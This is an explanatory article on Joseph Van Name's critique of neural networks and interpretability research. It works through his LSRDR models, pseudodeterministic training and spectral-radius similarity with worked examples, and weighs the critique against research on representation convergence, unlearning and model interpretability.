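# Joseph Van Name's criticism of neural networks, interpretability research and the alignment community

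## Who Joseph Van Name is and the mathematics behind the criticism

Joseph Van Name is a mathematician and cryptocurrency developer who has written since 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Van Name's posts and comments include technical notes on an unusual family of machine-learning models, as well as criticism of neural networks, the research that tries to explain them, and the alignment community. The criticism draws on the technical notes. When Van Name calls neural networks messy, it is in comparison with a kind of model that Van Name designed and has trained many times.

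In a self-introduction of July 2023, Van Name mentioned a PhD in mathematics, the creation of a cryptocurrency, and a construction called the LSRDR, short for L2,d-spectral radius dimensionality reduction. The LSRDR began as a tool for evaluating the security of block ciphers, such as the widely used AES, which scramble a message in pieces of fixed length under a secret key. Van Name later thought that LSRDRs might also help people understand machine-learning models, but did not expect them to replace deep neural networks. When a reader showed interest, Van Name answered that it was too early to say much about how best to use them.

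Van Name argues that trained neural networks hold so much random information that nobody can understand them well. He thinks researchers would do better to build models that are understandable from the start, even if those models perform somewhat worse, than to explain networks after training them. He also says the alignment community neglects the mathematics needed to build such models.

Van Name never set these out in a single essay. They come up in threads that were often about something else:

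- July 2023: the self-introduction. On 4 August Van Name added a complaint that people on the site "seem to dislike mathematics", an early form of the third objection.
- By October 2023: a thread on the risks of interpretability research, where Van Name proposed inherently interpretable models as a safer alternative.
- October 2023: the discussion of Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a post about a plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to translate what trained networks know into more transparent software and then prove that software safe. Van Name suggested starting with systems that people can prove theorems about.
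- Between October 2023 and September 2024: a short post comparing two networks trained on the same data, a thread on making trained models forget things, and a thread on interesting the mathematician Terence Tao in alignment, where Van Name also protested against downvotes.
- By 28 May 2025: a post on computing LSRDRs without gradients, with questions from a reader about what the method offers.

### Training from a random start

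A neural network is a model made of layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve a score for how well the model is doing. Van Name usually uses a fitness function, which is a score to be made as large as possible. Most of the field uses a loss function, which is the same idea with the sign reversed. In gradient ascent, a computer works out which small change to the weights would raise the fitness fastest, makes that change, and repeats the step many times. The equivalent method for lowering a loss is gradient descent.

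Engineers usually start the weights at random. If all the units in a layer began with the same weights, they would all receive the same corrections and never learn different functions. Training then improves the weights in small steps and can stop at a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves even though a distant setting may be better. Two runs with different starting weights therefore generally end with different weights. Some of the differences are trivial, because renumbering the units in a layer doesn't change what the network computes. The first objection concerns the nontrivial differences.

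Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the computations inside it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the usual argument for it, that people who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot reliably predict dangerous behaviour such as deception, and so struggle to rule it out. Van Name shares the worry about opacity, but wants to change the fitness function and the model so that training leaves less to explain, rather than take the trained network as given, as mechanistic interpretability does.

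### The similarity score and the LSRDR

Van Name's models consist of matrices, square tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. An eigenvalue of a matrix is a factor, sometimes complex, by which it scales some nonzero vector without otherwise changing it. The spectral radius $\rho(A)$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$. Van Name's post *Interpreting a dimensionality reduction of a collection of matrices* also gives it as the limit of $\|A^n\|^{1/n}$, the long-run growth rate per step as one applies the matrix repeatedly.

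The other ingredient is the tensor product $A\otimes B$, formed by replacing each entry $a$ of $A$ with the block $aB$. If $A$ has $n$ rows and $B$ has $d$, $A\otimes B$ has $nd$ rows.

Now take two lists of real matrices of equal length, $A_1,\dots,A_r$ and $B_1,\dots,B_r$. The matrices in the second list may differ in size from those in the first. Van Name defines the L2-spectral radius similarity of the two lists as

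$$\frac{\rho(A_1\otimes B_1+\cdots+A_r\otimes B_r)}{\rho(A_1\otimes A_1+\cdots+A_r\otimes A_r)^{1/2}\;\rho(B_1\otimes B_1+\cdots+B_r\otimes B_r)^{1/2}}.$$

The numerator pairs each matrix with its counterpart in the other list. The two factors below it pair each list with itself, so multiplying a whole list by a constant doesn't change the score. For complex matrices, each product uses the complex conjugate of its second matrix. The score always lies between 0 and 1, by a generalisation of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If every matrix is a single number, the two lists are vectors $u$ and $v$, and the formula reduces to $|\langle u,v\rangle|/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, the absolute value of the cosine similarity that programmers routinely use to compare vectors.

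Van Name's experiments with random matrices help show what counts as a high score. Two unrelated lists of $r$ matrices with independent Gaussian entries score about $1/\sqrt r$, so the baseline for lists of a hundred matrices is about 0.1. When three quarters of the entries in a random list are set to zero at random, the new list scores about 0.5 against the original. Cutting every matrix down to its top-left corner, with half the rows and half the columns, also keeps a quarter of the entries, but that list scores about 0.71. Van Name concludes that a smaller matrix can be a more efficient summary than a large one with most entries set to zero.

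An LSRDR is the result of looking for the best such summary. Fix the large matrices $A_1,\dots,A_r$, each $n$ by $n$, and choose a smaller size $d$. The fitness function in Van Name's introduction is

$$L(X_1,\dots,X_r)=\frac{\rho(A_1\otimes X_1+\cdots+A_r\otimes X_r)}{\rho(X_1\otimes X_1+\cdots+X_r\otimes X_r)^{1/2}},$$

where the $X_j$ are $d$-by-$d$ matrices. This is the similarity without the factor that depends only on the $A_j$, and since those stay fixed, the same $X_j$ maximise both. Any list $(X_1,\dots,X_r)$ that locally maximises $L$ is an LSRDR of $(A_1,\dots,A_r)$. With a hundred matrices of size 100 by 100 and $d=5$, training would reduce a million numbers to 2,500.

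Van Name reports, as an experimental finding and not a theorem, that after training there are typically two rectangular matrices $R$ and $S$ and a constant $\lambda$ such that $X_j=\lambda RA_jS$ for every $j$. The same pair of matrices thus compresses the entire list. The product $P=SR$ is then a projection ($P^2=P$), a matrix that keeps one part of the space and discards another. $P$ helps in deciding whether two runs have produced the same model. Multiplying all the $X_j$ by a constant, or rewriting them all in new coordinates as $CX_jC^{-1}$, leaves the fitness unchanged, so two runs may end with different numbers but equivalent answers that have the same $P$. When $dr$ is much smaller than $2n$, however, the pair $R,S$ has more free numbers than the $X_j$ can determine, and the LSRDR alone no longer determines a unique $P$.

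### Two examples with $d=1$

The smallest case shows most of this by hand. Neither of the following examples is Van Name's; they are illustrations. When $d=1$, each $X_j$ is a single number $x_j$, and for two matrices the fitness becomes

$$\frac{\rho(x_1A_1+x_2A_2)}{\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}}.$$

The task is to find a linear combination of the two matrices that has as large an eigenvalue as possible relative to the size of its coefficients.

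Let

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The blend is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, $2x_1+x_2$ and $x_1$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first is at most $\sqrt5\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$, with equality exactly when $(x_1,x_2)$ is proportional to $(2,1)$. The second is at most $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$ and creates no other local optimum. So every run of gradient ascent from an ordinary random start ends at $(2,1)$, up to a constant factor.

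The numerator of the similarity is the spectral radius of $2A_1+A_2$, which has diagonal entries 5 and 2, so it is 5. The first factor in the denominator is the square root of the spectral radius of $A_1\otimes A_1+A_2\otimes A_2$, which has diagonal entries 5, 2, 2 and 1, so it is $\sqrt5$. The second factor is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}=\sqrt5$. The similarity is therefore $5/(\sqrt5\cdot\sqrt5)=1$.

That is a perfect score, even though $P$ keeps only the first coordinate and so discards the second diagonal entries, 1 and 0. A similarity of 1 means that the small list reproduces the dominant behaviour of the large one. The reduction can still lose other information, so the score is not always a reliable measure of fidelity.

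Now change the matrices to

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The blend has eigenvalues $2x_1$ and $x_2$, so the fitness is the larger of $2|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, divided by $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}$. Its maximum is 2, at $(1,0)$. The point $(0,1)$ is also a local optimum, because the fitness there is only 1 but falls with any small step away, for example to about 0.995 at $(0.1,1)$. The boundary between them is $2|x_1|=|x_2|$, so if the starting direction is uniformly random, about 70 per cent of runs climb to $(1,0)$ and about 30 per cent get stuck at $(0,1)$. The matrices don't have to be exactly diagonal, because both peaks remain after a sufficiently small change to their entries.

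Replacing the 2 with a 1 makes the two optima tie. Each then has similarity 1 to the original matrices, but their similarity to each other is 0. Van Name points out that this similarity is therefore not transitive.

### Pseudodeterministic training

Van Name calls training "pseudodeterministic" if it ends at the same model whatever the random starting point. The first example meets this condition, apart from the harmless constant, but in the second the final numbers depend partly on where the run began. Van Name's strict definition requires the fitness function to have exactly one local optimum. A single best answer is not enough, since the second example also has one, at $(1,0)$, and three runs in ten still miss it. Ordinary linear regression meets the definition if the data are rich enough to fix the coefficients. Van Name argues that models with this property are easier to interpret, a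 claim that needs its own defence.

LSRDRs usually pass as well, according to Van Name, but their definition doesn't guarantee it, as the second example shows. Van Name tests a model by training it several times from different starting points, and presumes that there is only one local optimum if every run finishes in the same place. This is a reasonable test, but it can miss an optimum that few starting points lead to. In the second example, ten runs would all agree only about 3 per cent of the time, so the test would nearly always reveal more than one optimum. But if the 2 in $A_1$ becomes 64, the inferior optimum at $(0,1)$ attracts only about one start in a hundred, and ten runs will miss it about nine times in ten.

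An optimum that hard to find may not do much harm. When uniqueness fails, Van Name treats it as a matter of degree and looks at how often two independent runs produce the same model. This happens about 58 per cent of the time for the version with 2 and about 98 per cent for the version with 64.

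## The objection that neural networks are full of random information

Van Name's most basic objection is that a trained network still carries traces of the random numbers it started from. Van Name wrote in *Joseph Van Name's Shortform* that a trained model should ideally keep none of this random information, which is the aim of pseudodeterministic training. People trying to explain such a model would not have to wonder whether some part of it was an accident of the training run. Van Name thinks neural networks fail badly by this standard and says they look like the work of engineers, not mathematicians.

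Trained weights certainly contain random numbers left over from initialization. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* noted that very wide networks are almost linear in their weights. The usual explanation is that training barely changes any single weight, so the final weights stay close to their starting values. But networks with different weights can compute the same thing, so Van Name's objection is serious only if the randomness also affects the networks' internal features or outputs.

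### Two networks trained on the same random strings

Van Name tested this with a small experiment:

1. Draw a random collection of pairs $(a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are both strings of 32 bits.
2. Train two networks to produce $b$ when given $a$, by minimising the average squared error.
3. Feed every $a$ to both networks and record the activations, the numbers that the units inside produce.
4. Normalise each network's activations to have mean zero and identity covariance, which means that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
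5. Turn each normalised vector $x$ into the matrix $xx^T$, and compute the L2-spectral radius similarity of the two lists of matrices.

The two networks scored worse than random vectors. Van Name concluded that trained networks "retain too much random or pseudorandom data and are way too messy" for anyone to understand well. Van Name did not give the size of the networks, the number of pairs, the layer compared, the final training error or either score.

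When the pairs are random, nothing about $a$ helps to predict $b$, so a network can only memorise them. It can do this in many ways, and nothing in the data favours one over another. With photographs, a network that detects edges will do better on nearly any image, so separate networks are more likely to learn similar features. Van Name's experiment is fair evidence that networks memorise in ways that depend on where they started. This is relevant to large language models, which memorise some of their training text, but the experiment provides little evidence about the patterns they learn.

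A second problem is that the normalisation gives minor noisy directions as much weight as major ones. Suppose two layers of 256 units agree exactly in 32 directions, which hold 99 per cent of the variance, and contain unrelated noise in the other 224. With Gaussian activations and very many inputs, the similarity is almost exactly 1 before rescaling and $(32+2)/(256+2)$, or about 0.13, after it.

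That is still far above the score of unrelated vectors, so the normalisation alone doesn't explain a result worse than random. The formula suggests another cause. For matrices of the form $xx^T$ and $yy^T$, the numerator of the similarity is

$$\max_{\|M\|_F=1}\;\sum_{j=1}^r (x_j^TMy_j)^2,$$

where $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. The maximum is at least the average over any orthonormal basis of matrices, so with $n$ units in each layer the numerator is at least $\frac1{n^2}\sum_j\|x_j\|^2\|y_j\|^2$. After normalisation this is about $r$, provided that the lengths of the vectors in one network are unrelated to the lengths in the other. Independent Gaussian vectors already sit close to this minimum when $r$ is much larger than $n^2$, and they score about $1/(n+2)$.

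With that many inputs, then, a lack of agreement between two networks can hardly push their score below the random one. A larger denominator can, and the denominator grows when some inputs produce much longer activation vectors than others. If the average of $\|x\|^4$ is twice the Gaussian value in both networks, and the numerator stays the same, the score falls by at least half. So a score below the random one may reflect uneven activations rather than extra disorder. Van Name could check this by shuffling one network's activations among the inputs and recomputing the score, which would keep the unevenness and destroy any agreement. Scoring two untrained networks as well would separate the effect of training from that of the starting weights.

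### Networks trained on real data

Researchers have compared separately trained networks for over a decade, and the choice of measure has been a problem throughout. Kornblith, Norouzi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced a measure called centered kernel alignment. If $X$ and $Y$ are tables of centred activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, the linear version is

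$$\frac{\|Y^TX\|_F^2}{\|X^TX\|_F\,\|Y^TY\|_F}.$$

The similarity measure used by Kornblith and colleagues gives more weight to directions with more variance, whereas Van Name's normalisation removes differences in variance. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. Their measure picked the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that normalises much as Van Name did, was right no more than about 11 per cent of the time, so it largely missed how much the networks had in common.

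*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones resembled each other more. The agreement between language and vision models was less impressive. Huh and colleagues measured how far two models agreed on which items were most similar to a given item, and the best score was about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot still to explain.

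"Similar" can also mean different things in this research. Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, contrast the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of similarities between items, with work on "rosetta neurons", individual units in different models that respond to the same pattern. Matching units would help an interpretability researcher more, because an explanation of one unit would carry over to another network. Penn Engineering's *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* describes research that compared networks' predictions instead. Different image classifiers followed a similar path during training, from uninformed predictions to correct ones, but their predictions could agree even if their inner features did not.

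More recent results are mixed. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and colleagues (2025) translated the vectors that one text model assigns to passages into those of another model, without any examples of matching pairs. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, which would be very hard to achieve if each model arranged its passages in its own random way. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger networks get higher scores on common similarity measures partly because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

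There is also a proof, by Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang (2025), for deep linear networks, a simplified case that leaves out the nonlinear step between layers. Training on small random batches of data leads two such networks to the same representation up to a rotation, even though most of the best solutions don't have this property. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, compares the networks to students who use different textbooks and end up with the same mental map. The result is close to what Van Name wants from a model, since a rotation is as harmless as the change of coordinates in an LSRDR. But real networks are not linear, and the proof also shows several ways the agreement can break down.

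The best recent evidence for Van Name comes from interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a larger network's activations, to break them up into many candidate features of which only a few are active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. With about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. The language model was the same every time, so this result doesn't show randomness in the model. It does show that the features a researcher finds depend heavily on chance, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to learn what the network computes.

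Given these studies, the general form of Van Name's claim looks too strong. Networks trained on real data share much of their structure, especially the broad relations between items. The claim holds up better for fine detail, which is often what someone reverse-engineering a network is looking for.

### The isomorphism test

Van Name proposed a more direct test in a LessWrong exchange about singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many weight settings are equivalent. A commenter with about five years in machine learning had said that the theory explains an old puzzle, namely why large networks have so many local optima with nearly the same loss. The answer was that symmetries relate many of these optima to one another. Van Name took this to mean that all large networks are isomorphic or nearly so, and suggested checking:

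1. Train a network $M$ on dataset $A$ and a network $N$ on dataset $B$.
2. Slowly switch both over to a third dataset, $C$, until they train on nothing else.
3. Train a translation between them that computes the value of every node in $M$ perfectly from the nodes in $N$.
4. Check that the two networks give exactly the same output for every possible input.

Van Name reported that some of the models built for cryptocurrency research come close to this standard. Two runs on the same data reach fitness levels that differ by about $10^{-13}$, a rounding error, and Van Name can then find an exact isomorphism. Van Name had not seen this with neural networks, and cited a 2020 Harvard undergraduate thesis in which Sorensen looked for isomorphisms among 1,000 small trained models and found none. Van Name conceded that matching nodes one to one might be too simple.

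The notes *Symmetries of Neural Networks* describe symmetries, made up of node exchanges and a generalisation of sign flips, that give a large network immense numbers of equivalent copies of its best weights. For a single hidden layer of 32 units with a symmetric activation function such as tanh, exchanges and sign flips alone give $2^{32}\times 32!$ copies, or about $10^{45}$. But these symmetries don't make every optimum a copy of every other. The commenter replied that the theory predicts several families of optima, with equivalent networks inside each family and different losses between families. Two networks that failed Van Name's test might belong to different families, so the failure wouldn't refute the theory.

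Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Git Re-Basin*. They took two separately trained image classifiers, renumbered the units of one to match the other as closely as possible, and averaged the weights. When the networks were wide enough, the averaged network did about as well as the originals, which would be unlikely if the two had only their scores in common. This result is still weaker than what Van Name asked for, which is agreement on every possible input. Two networks that agree on nearly all photographs but disagree on pictures of static would fail that test. The requirement is reasonable for a mathematical object, but too strict for deciding whether an explanation of one network would be useful for another.

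### The failure on XOR

In the comments on *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Van Name also described training a plain network "on a couple of occasions" to compute the XOR of five bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The network could not even memorise the outputs, although there are only 32 possible inputs. Van Name found this striking because networks usually memorise random information easily, and took it as a sign that they learn best when they can stay close to linear functions.

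A network can certainly represent the function. The textbook chapter *Breaking Through* explains that one hidden layer is enough to compute the parity of any number of bits. For five bits, let $s$ be their sum. Then

$$s-2\max(s-1,0)+2\max(s-2,0)-2\max(s-3,0)+2\max(s-4,0)$$

is 0 when $s$ is even and 1 when it is odd, so five ordinary units will do.

Finding those weights by training is harder. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so four or fewer of the five bits give no hint of it, and a network that learns by small improvements gets little guidance at first. The difficulty grows in the general problem that *The subset parity learning problem* describes, where the answer is the parity of a secret subset of the bits. But five bits is not many, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, had already trained networks on parity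 problems of two to eight bits. Van Name's failure therefore probably came from the network's size or the training settings, neither of which Van Name described.

Language models give further evidence against a general weakness with XOR. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Sam Marks set out to disprove Rohin Shah's claim that if a language model represents two features linearly, it also represents their XOR linearly. Marks tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a feature off a model's activations, and found that Shah was right. The probes worked even for combinations with no obvious use, such as whether a statement is true or the word "banana" is present, but not both. A commenter showed that this has a limit, because a model would need at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions to represent every XOR of $n$ features in this way, or about $10^{15}$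 for 100 features. Even so, language models represent XORs of two features without anyone training them to do so.

### Prime numbers and the Riemann hypothesis

In a comment on *Black swans in AI safety*, Van Name saw no evidence that large language models were equipped to understand the structure behind prime numbers. But Van Name went on to suggest using transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to study Laver-like algebras, a mathematical subject Van Name has researched since about 2015.

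There was some reason for doubt at the time. In *Revisiting the Manifold Hypothesis*, Rocke set out a challenge with Alexander Kolpakov to predict the locations of new primes from those of earlier ones. Rocke argued that any model's success rate must fall towards zero, and cited experiments by Yang-Hui He in which networks that could handle sophisticated vision tasks identified primes with a true positive rate of no more than 0.1 per cent. The challenge offered $100 for each percentage point of success, and nobody had entered by 8 April 2024. One reader objected that a person who had never been told what a prime is would also do badly.

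Van Name's remark became outdated in 2026. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude had made a major advance on the distribution of primes, but stressed that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized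 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The hypothesis is about exactly the structure that Van Name had in mind. It is equivalent to a bound on how far the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, can stray from a smooth estimate $\mathrm{Li}(x)$:

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant $C$ and all $x\ge2$. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the bound puts the estimate within about 1.1 million of that. This doesn't tell anyone where the next prime is, so Rocke's challenge is as hard as before. But a language model helped to prove the most famous conjecture about the primes, which is strong evidence that such models can work with their structure.

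The proof does not answer the complaint about random information, because a network can find a proof and still be impossible to interpret. Mathematicians can trust this proof without understanding Claude's weights because a computer has checked its steps.

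## The case for building interpretable models instead of explaining networks

Van Name wants to replace neural networks with models that people can prove theorems about, and sees better tools for explaining networks as the fallback. Van Name hopes that "spectral" methods, which rely on eigenvalues as LSRDRs do, will improve until AI companies choose them over networks or use them to make up for networks' weaknesses. If that never happens, spectral methods could still handle narrow problems or serve as single layers in a larger system.

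Van Name would also like the data inside models to have more structure. Language models commonly represent a word as a long list of numbers. In a discussion of applying LSRDRs to GPT, Van Name said that vectors of length 4096 were hard to work with and that 64-by-64 matrices would be better. Both hold 4,096 numbers, but matrices can be multiplied together and have eigenvalues. They also leave less room for arbitrary choices, since rewriting a set of vectors in new coordinates takes a 4096-by-4096 matrix, with almost 17 million free numbers, while rewriting the matrices as $CAC^{-1}$ takes a $C$ with only 4,096. Engineers would have to train the model to use the numbers as matrices from the start, because cutting an existing vector into 64 rows would gain nothing.

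Van Name also gives safety as a reason. In a 2023 comment, Van Name agreed that interpretability research is risky, said people should carefully consider whether to do it, and proposed developing a different kind of model as a safer alternative. Elliot Mckernon explains the risk in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, written for the group Convergence Analysis. Understanding a model makes it easier to improve, so research meant for safety can also make AI more powerful. Mckernon's examples include two papers on improving AI capabilities that cited Anthropic's interpretability work as a main motivation.

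Findings about LSRDRs are less likely to help anyone build a stronger language model, which counts in favour of Van Name's proposal. But Van Name also wants these models to eventually compete with neural networks. If they do, research on them will also advance capabilities, and the proposal will be safer only if the models stay understandable as they grow.

### The argument from a unique optimum

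Van Name's main argument starts from pseudodeterministic training, where there is only one local optimum, so the trained model depends only on the data and the fitness function. Van Name adds that such a model has every symmetry of the data, and gives a short proof for one family of models.

The data are pairs of vectors $(x,y)$, with a probability distribution $\mu$ that describes how often each pair occurs. The model $E$ turns a matrix $X$ into $A_1XA_1^*+\cdots+A_rXA_r^*$, where $A_j^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $A_j$. Its fitness is

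$$F(\mu,E)=\int\log\big(y^*E(xx^*)\,y\big)\,d\mu(x,y)-\log\|E\|.$$

The first term is large when $E$ gives a lot of weight to the correct $y$ for each $x$. The second term stops the model from raising its fitness just by making all its numbers bigger.

Now reverse every pair in the data to get $\mu^*$, and replace every $A_j$ in the model with $A_j^*$ to get $E^*$. Since $|y^*A_jx|=|x^*A_j^*y|$, the fitness doesn't change, provided that $E$ and $E^*$ have the same norm. Suppose that the data contain each pair as often as its reverse, so that $\mu^*=\mu$. Then

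$$F(\mu,E^*)=F(\mu^*,E^*)=F(\mu,E).$$

If $E$ is a best model, so is $E^*$. If there is only one best model, then $E^*=E$, so the model has the same symmetry as the data. The same reasoning works for any transformation that preserves the fitness when applied to the data and the model together.

The proof is correct, but it needs the optimum to be unique, which symmetry can rule out. In the earlier example with $d=1$, the two optima tie, at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Swapping the two matrices and renumbering the coordinates leaves the data unchanged and turns one optimum into the other. A symmetric answer would need coefficients of equal size, such as $(1,1)$, but these give the lowest possible fitness, about 0.71 instead of 1.

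Neural networks have the same problem, because swapping units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If a single setting of the weights were best, every such swap would have to leave it unchanged, so all the units in a layer would be identical and could do no more than one unit. An ordinary network can at most have a best setting that is unique apart from renumbering the units and similar changes.

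When Van Name repeatedly trained the family in the proof on random pairs, the runs disagreed only when the numbers were real and $r=1$. With $r=1$, the fitness falls to minus infinity wherever some $y^TA_1x$ is zero. For real numbers, these places form walls that gradient ascent cannot cross, and each region between walls has its own maximum, but with complex numbers training can go around them.

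### Removing unwanted data

Van Name applied the argument to unlearning, the removal of dangerous or unwanted knowledge from a trained model. In a comment on a LessWrong post about "deep forgetting", Van Name wrote that pseudodeterministic training would "kind of" solve the problem. Because such training reaches the same optimum from every starting point, Van Name argued, continuing to train the old model without the unwanted data would produce a model identical to one never trained on it.

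For example, a model could be a single number, chosen to minimise the total squared distance to the data 2, 4 and 9. Training gives the average, 5. If an engineer deletes the 9 and continues training, the model moves to 3, the average of 2 and 4, and retains no information about the 9.

When there are several local optima, deleted data can still determine which one the model ends up at, even after further training. In the earlier example with two optima, suppose that the nonzero entry of $A_2$ is 3 instead of 1 and that training has reached $(0,1)$, which is now the better optimum. If deleting some data lowers the 3 to 1, $(0,1)$ is still a local optimum, so further training leaves the model there with a fitness of 1, although $(1,0)$ would give 2.

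Van Name mentioned the danger that a partly retrained model might retain just enough of its earlier training to do harm. In the averaging example, if each step halves the distance to the new optimum, the model is still about 0.002 away after ten steps. Engineers would have to decide what remaining distance is acceptable.

The method also requires engineers to know which data to remove. A model may infer a dangerous fact from the harmless data that remain, and the unique optimum will then contain it. Engineers can already remove all influence of some data from a neural network by retraining it from scratch without them. Van Name's approach would save the cost of retraining, which is very large for a leading language model.

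### Unique is not the same as readable

In *When performing a dimensionality reduction on tensors, the trace is often zero*, Van Name argues that LSRDRs of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions) add no random information of their own and should therefore be much more interpretable than neural networks. The first claim is reasonable when the optimum is unique, but the second doesn't follow from it.

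A model that represents 50,000 words as 64-by-64 matrices contains about 205 million numbers. Even if every training run produces the same numbers, a person still has to work out what they mean. Randomness can also come from the data. Any model that memorises the random strings in Van Name's two-network experiment must store random information, even if its optimum is unique.

Amodei mentions mortgage assessments as a case where the law requires decisions to be explainable, which rules out opaque AI models. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that its model was the only optimum of its fitness function, but the applicant would still not know why the bank refused the loan. A model with a few readable rules would help more, even if other sets of rules fitted the data equally well.

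The LessWrong post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that replacing large blocks of trained numbers, which are commonly blamed for making AI hard to understand, may not help. If much of the complexity comes from the task, any model that does the task well will need much of that complexity too. Van Name accepts part of this argument, and thinks a model that reaches a global optimum should count as interpretable rather than high-performing, partly because people can only find global optima of fairly easy functions.

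Uniqueness does remove one obstacle, because researchers need to explain a pseudodeterministic model only once, and others can train the same model to check the explanation.

### The models Van Name has explained

The best evidence for Van Name's approach is a set of small models that can be described briefly once trained. One of these models starts from a model of noise in a quantum computer with $n$ qubits, or quantum bits. The noise completely scrambles one qubit, chosen at random. Physicists can write this process as a list of matrices, each with $2^n$ rows. Van Name trained an LSRDR of this list with $d=1$, in which case the LSRDR amounts to a single combination of the matrices.

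After rescaling, the trained combination had eigenvalues $0,1,\dots,n$, with $k$ appearing $\binom nk$ times. For six qubits, the eigenvalues from 0 to 6 appeared 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1 times. Van Name observed this in computer calculations and had not tried to prove it.

A short calculation explains the pattern at the best optimum. The list has four matrices for each qubit: the identity and the three Pauli matrices, the standard matrices for a single qubit. Let $a_i$ be the coefficient of the identity for qubit $i$, and let $b_i$ be the length of the vector formed by the coefficients of its Pauli matrices. If the coefficients are real, qubit $i$ contributes either $a_i+b_i$ or $a_i-b_i$ to each eigenvalue of the combination, so the largest eigenvalue is $\sum_i(a_i+b_i)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is greatest relative to the size of the coefficients when all the $a_i$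 and $b_i$ equal the same number $c$. Each qubit then contributes $2c$ or 0. After dividing by $2c$, the eigenvalue $k$ occurs $\binom nk$ times, once for each choice of $k$ contributing qubits. Allowing complex coefficients does not increase the maximum.

The calculation also shows that the optimum isn't unique. Only the length of each Pauli vector matters, not its direction, so different runs can end with different matrices that have the same eigenvalues. The noise is the same in all directions, so a unique optimum would have to be too. That would require every $b_i$ to be zero, which gives a lower fitness.

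Van Name's other main example uses the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system in which the length of a product is the product of the lengths. Multiplication by each of eight basis elements gives an 8-by-8 matrix. For real LSRDRs of these eight matrices, the best fitness Van Name found was $\sqrt d$ for every size $d$ from 1 to 8. The rule about lengths implies that every orthogonal projection onto $d$ dimensions gives a fitness of at least $\sqrt d$, but here, too, there is no proof that $\sqrt d$ is the maximum. Many projections again tie for best. With complex matrices, Van Name has only decimal values for the best fitness at some sizes.

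Van Name does have a proof in another case. The invertible matrices $U$ that minimise $\|U\|^2+\|U^{-1}\|^2$, where the norm squared is the sum of the squared entries, are unitary, meaning they preserve lengths. The singular values $s$ of $U$ are the factors by which it stretches space in perpendicular directions. The result follows because the quantity being minimised is the sum of $s^2+1/s^2$ over these values, and each term is smallest at $s=1$.

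In all three cases, the models are understandable because a description covers all of their many optima. That is a better standard than requiring a unique optimum, and Van Name uses it too, saying that researchers should prefer fitness functions whose optima they can completely describe. But the data in these examples were already tidy mathematical objects, so the examples give little idea of what an LSRDR of ordinary text or photographs would look like.

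Van Name has also tried to interpret the result of an evolutionary search, a collection of 68 four-element sets. Van Name applied a reversible operation to the collection 342 times and got an equivalent collection of only eight sets, but warned readers that the method doesn't carry over to deep neural networks.

### What the models can do so far

Van Name says openly that LSRDRs and similar models do worse than neural networks on most tasks, and that the only language task they can do is word embedding, which assigns a mathematical object to each word. A word embedding is only an early part of a language model and cannot answer a question or write a sentence.

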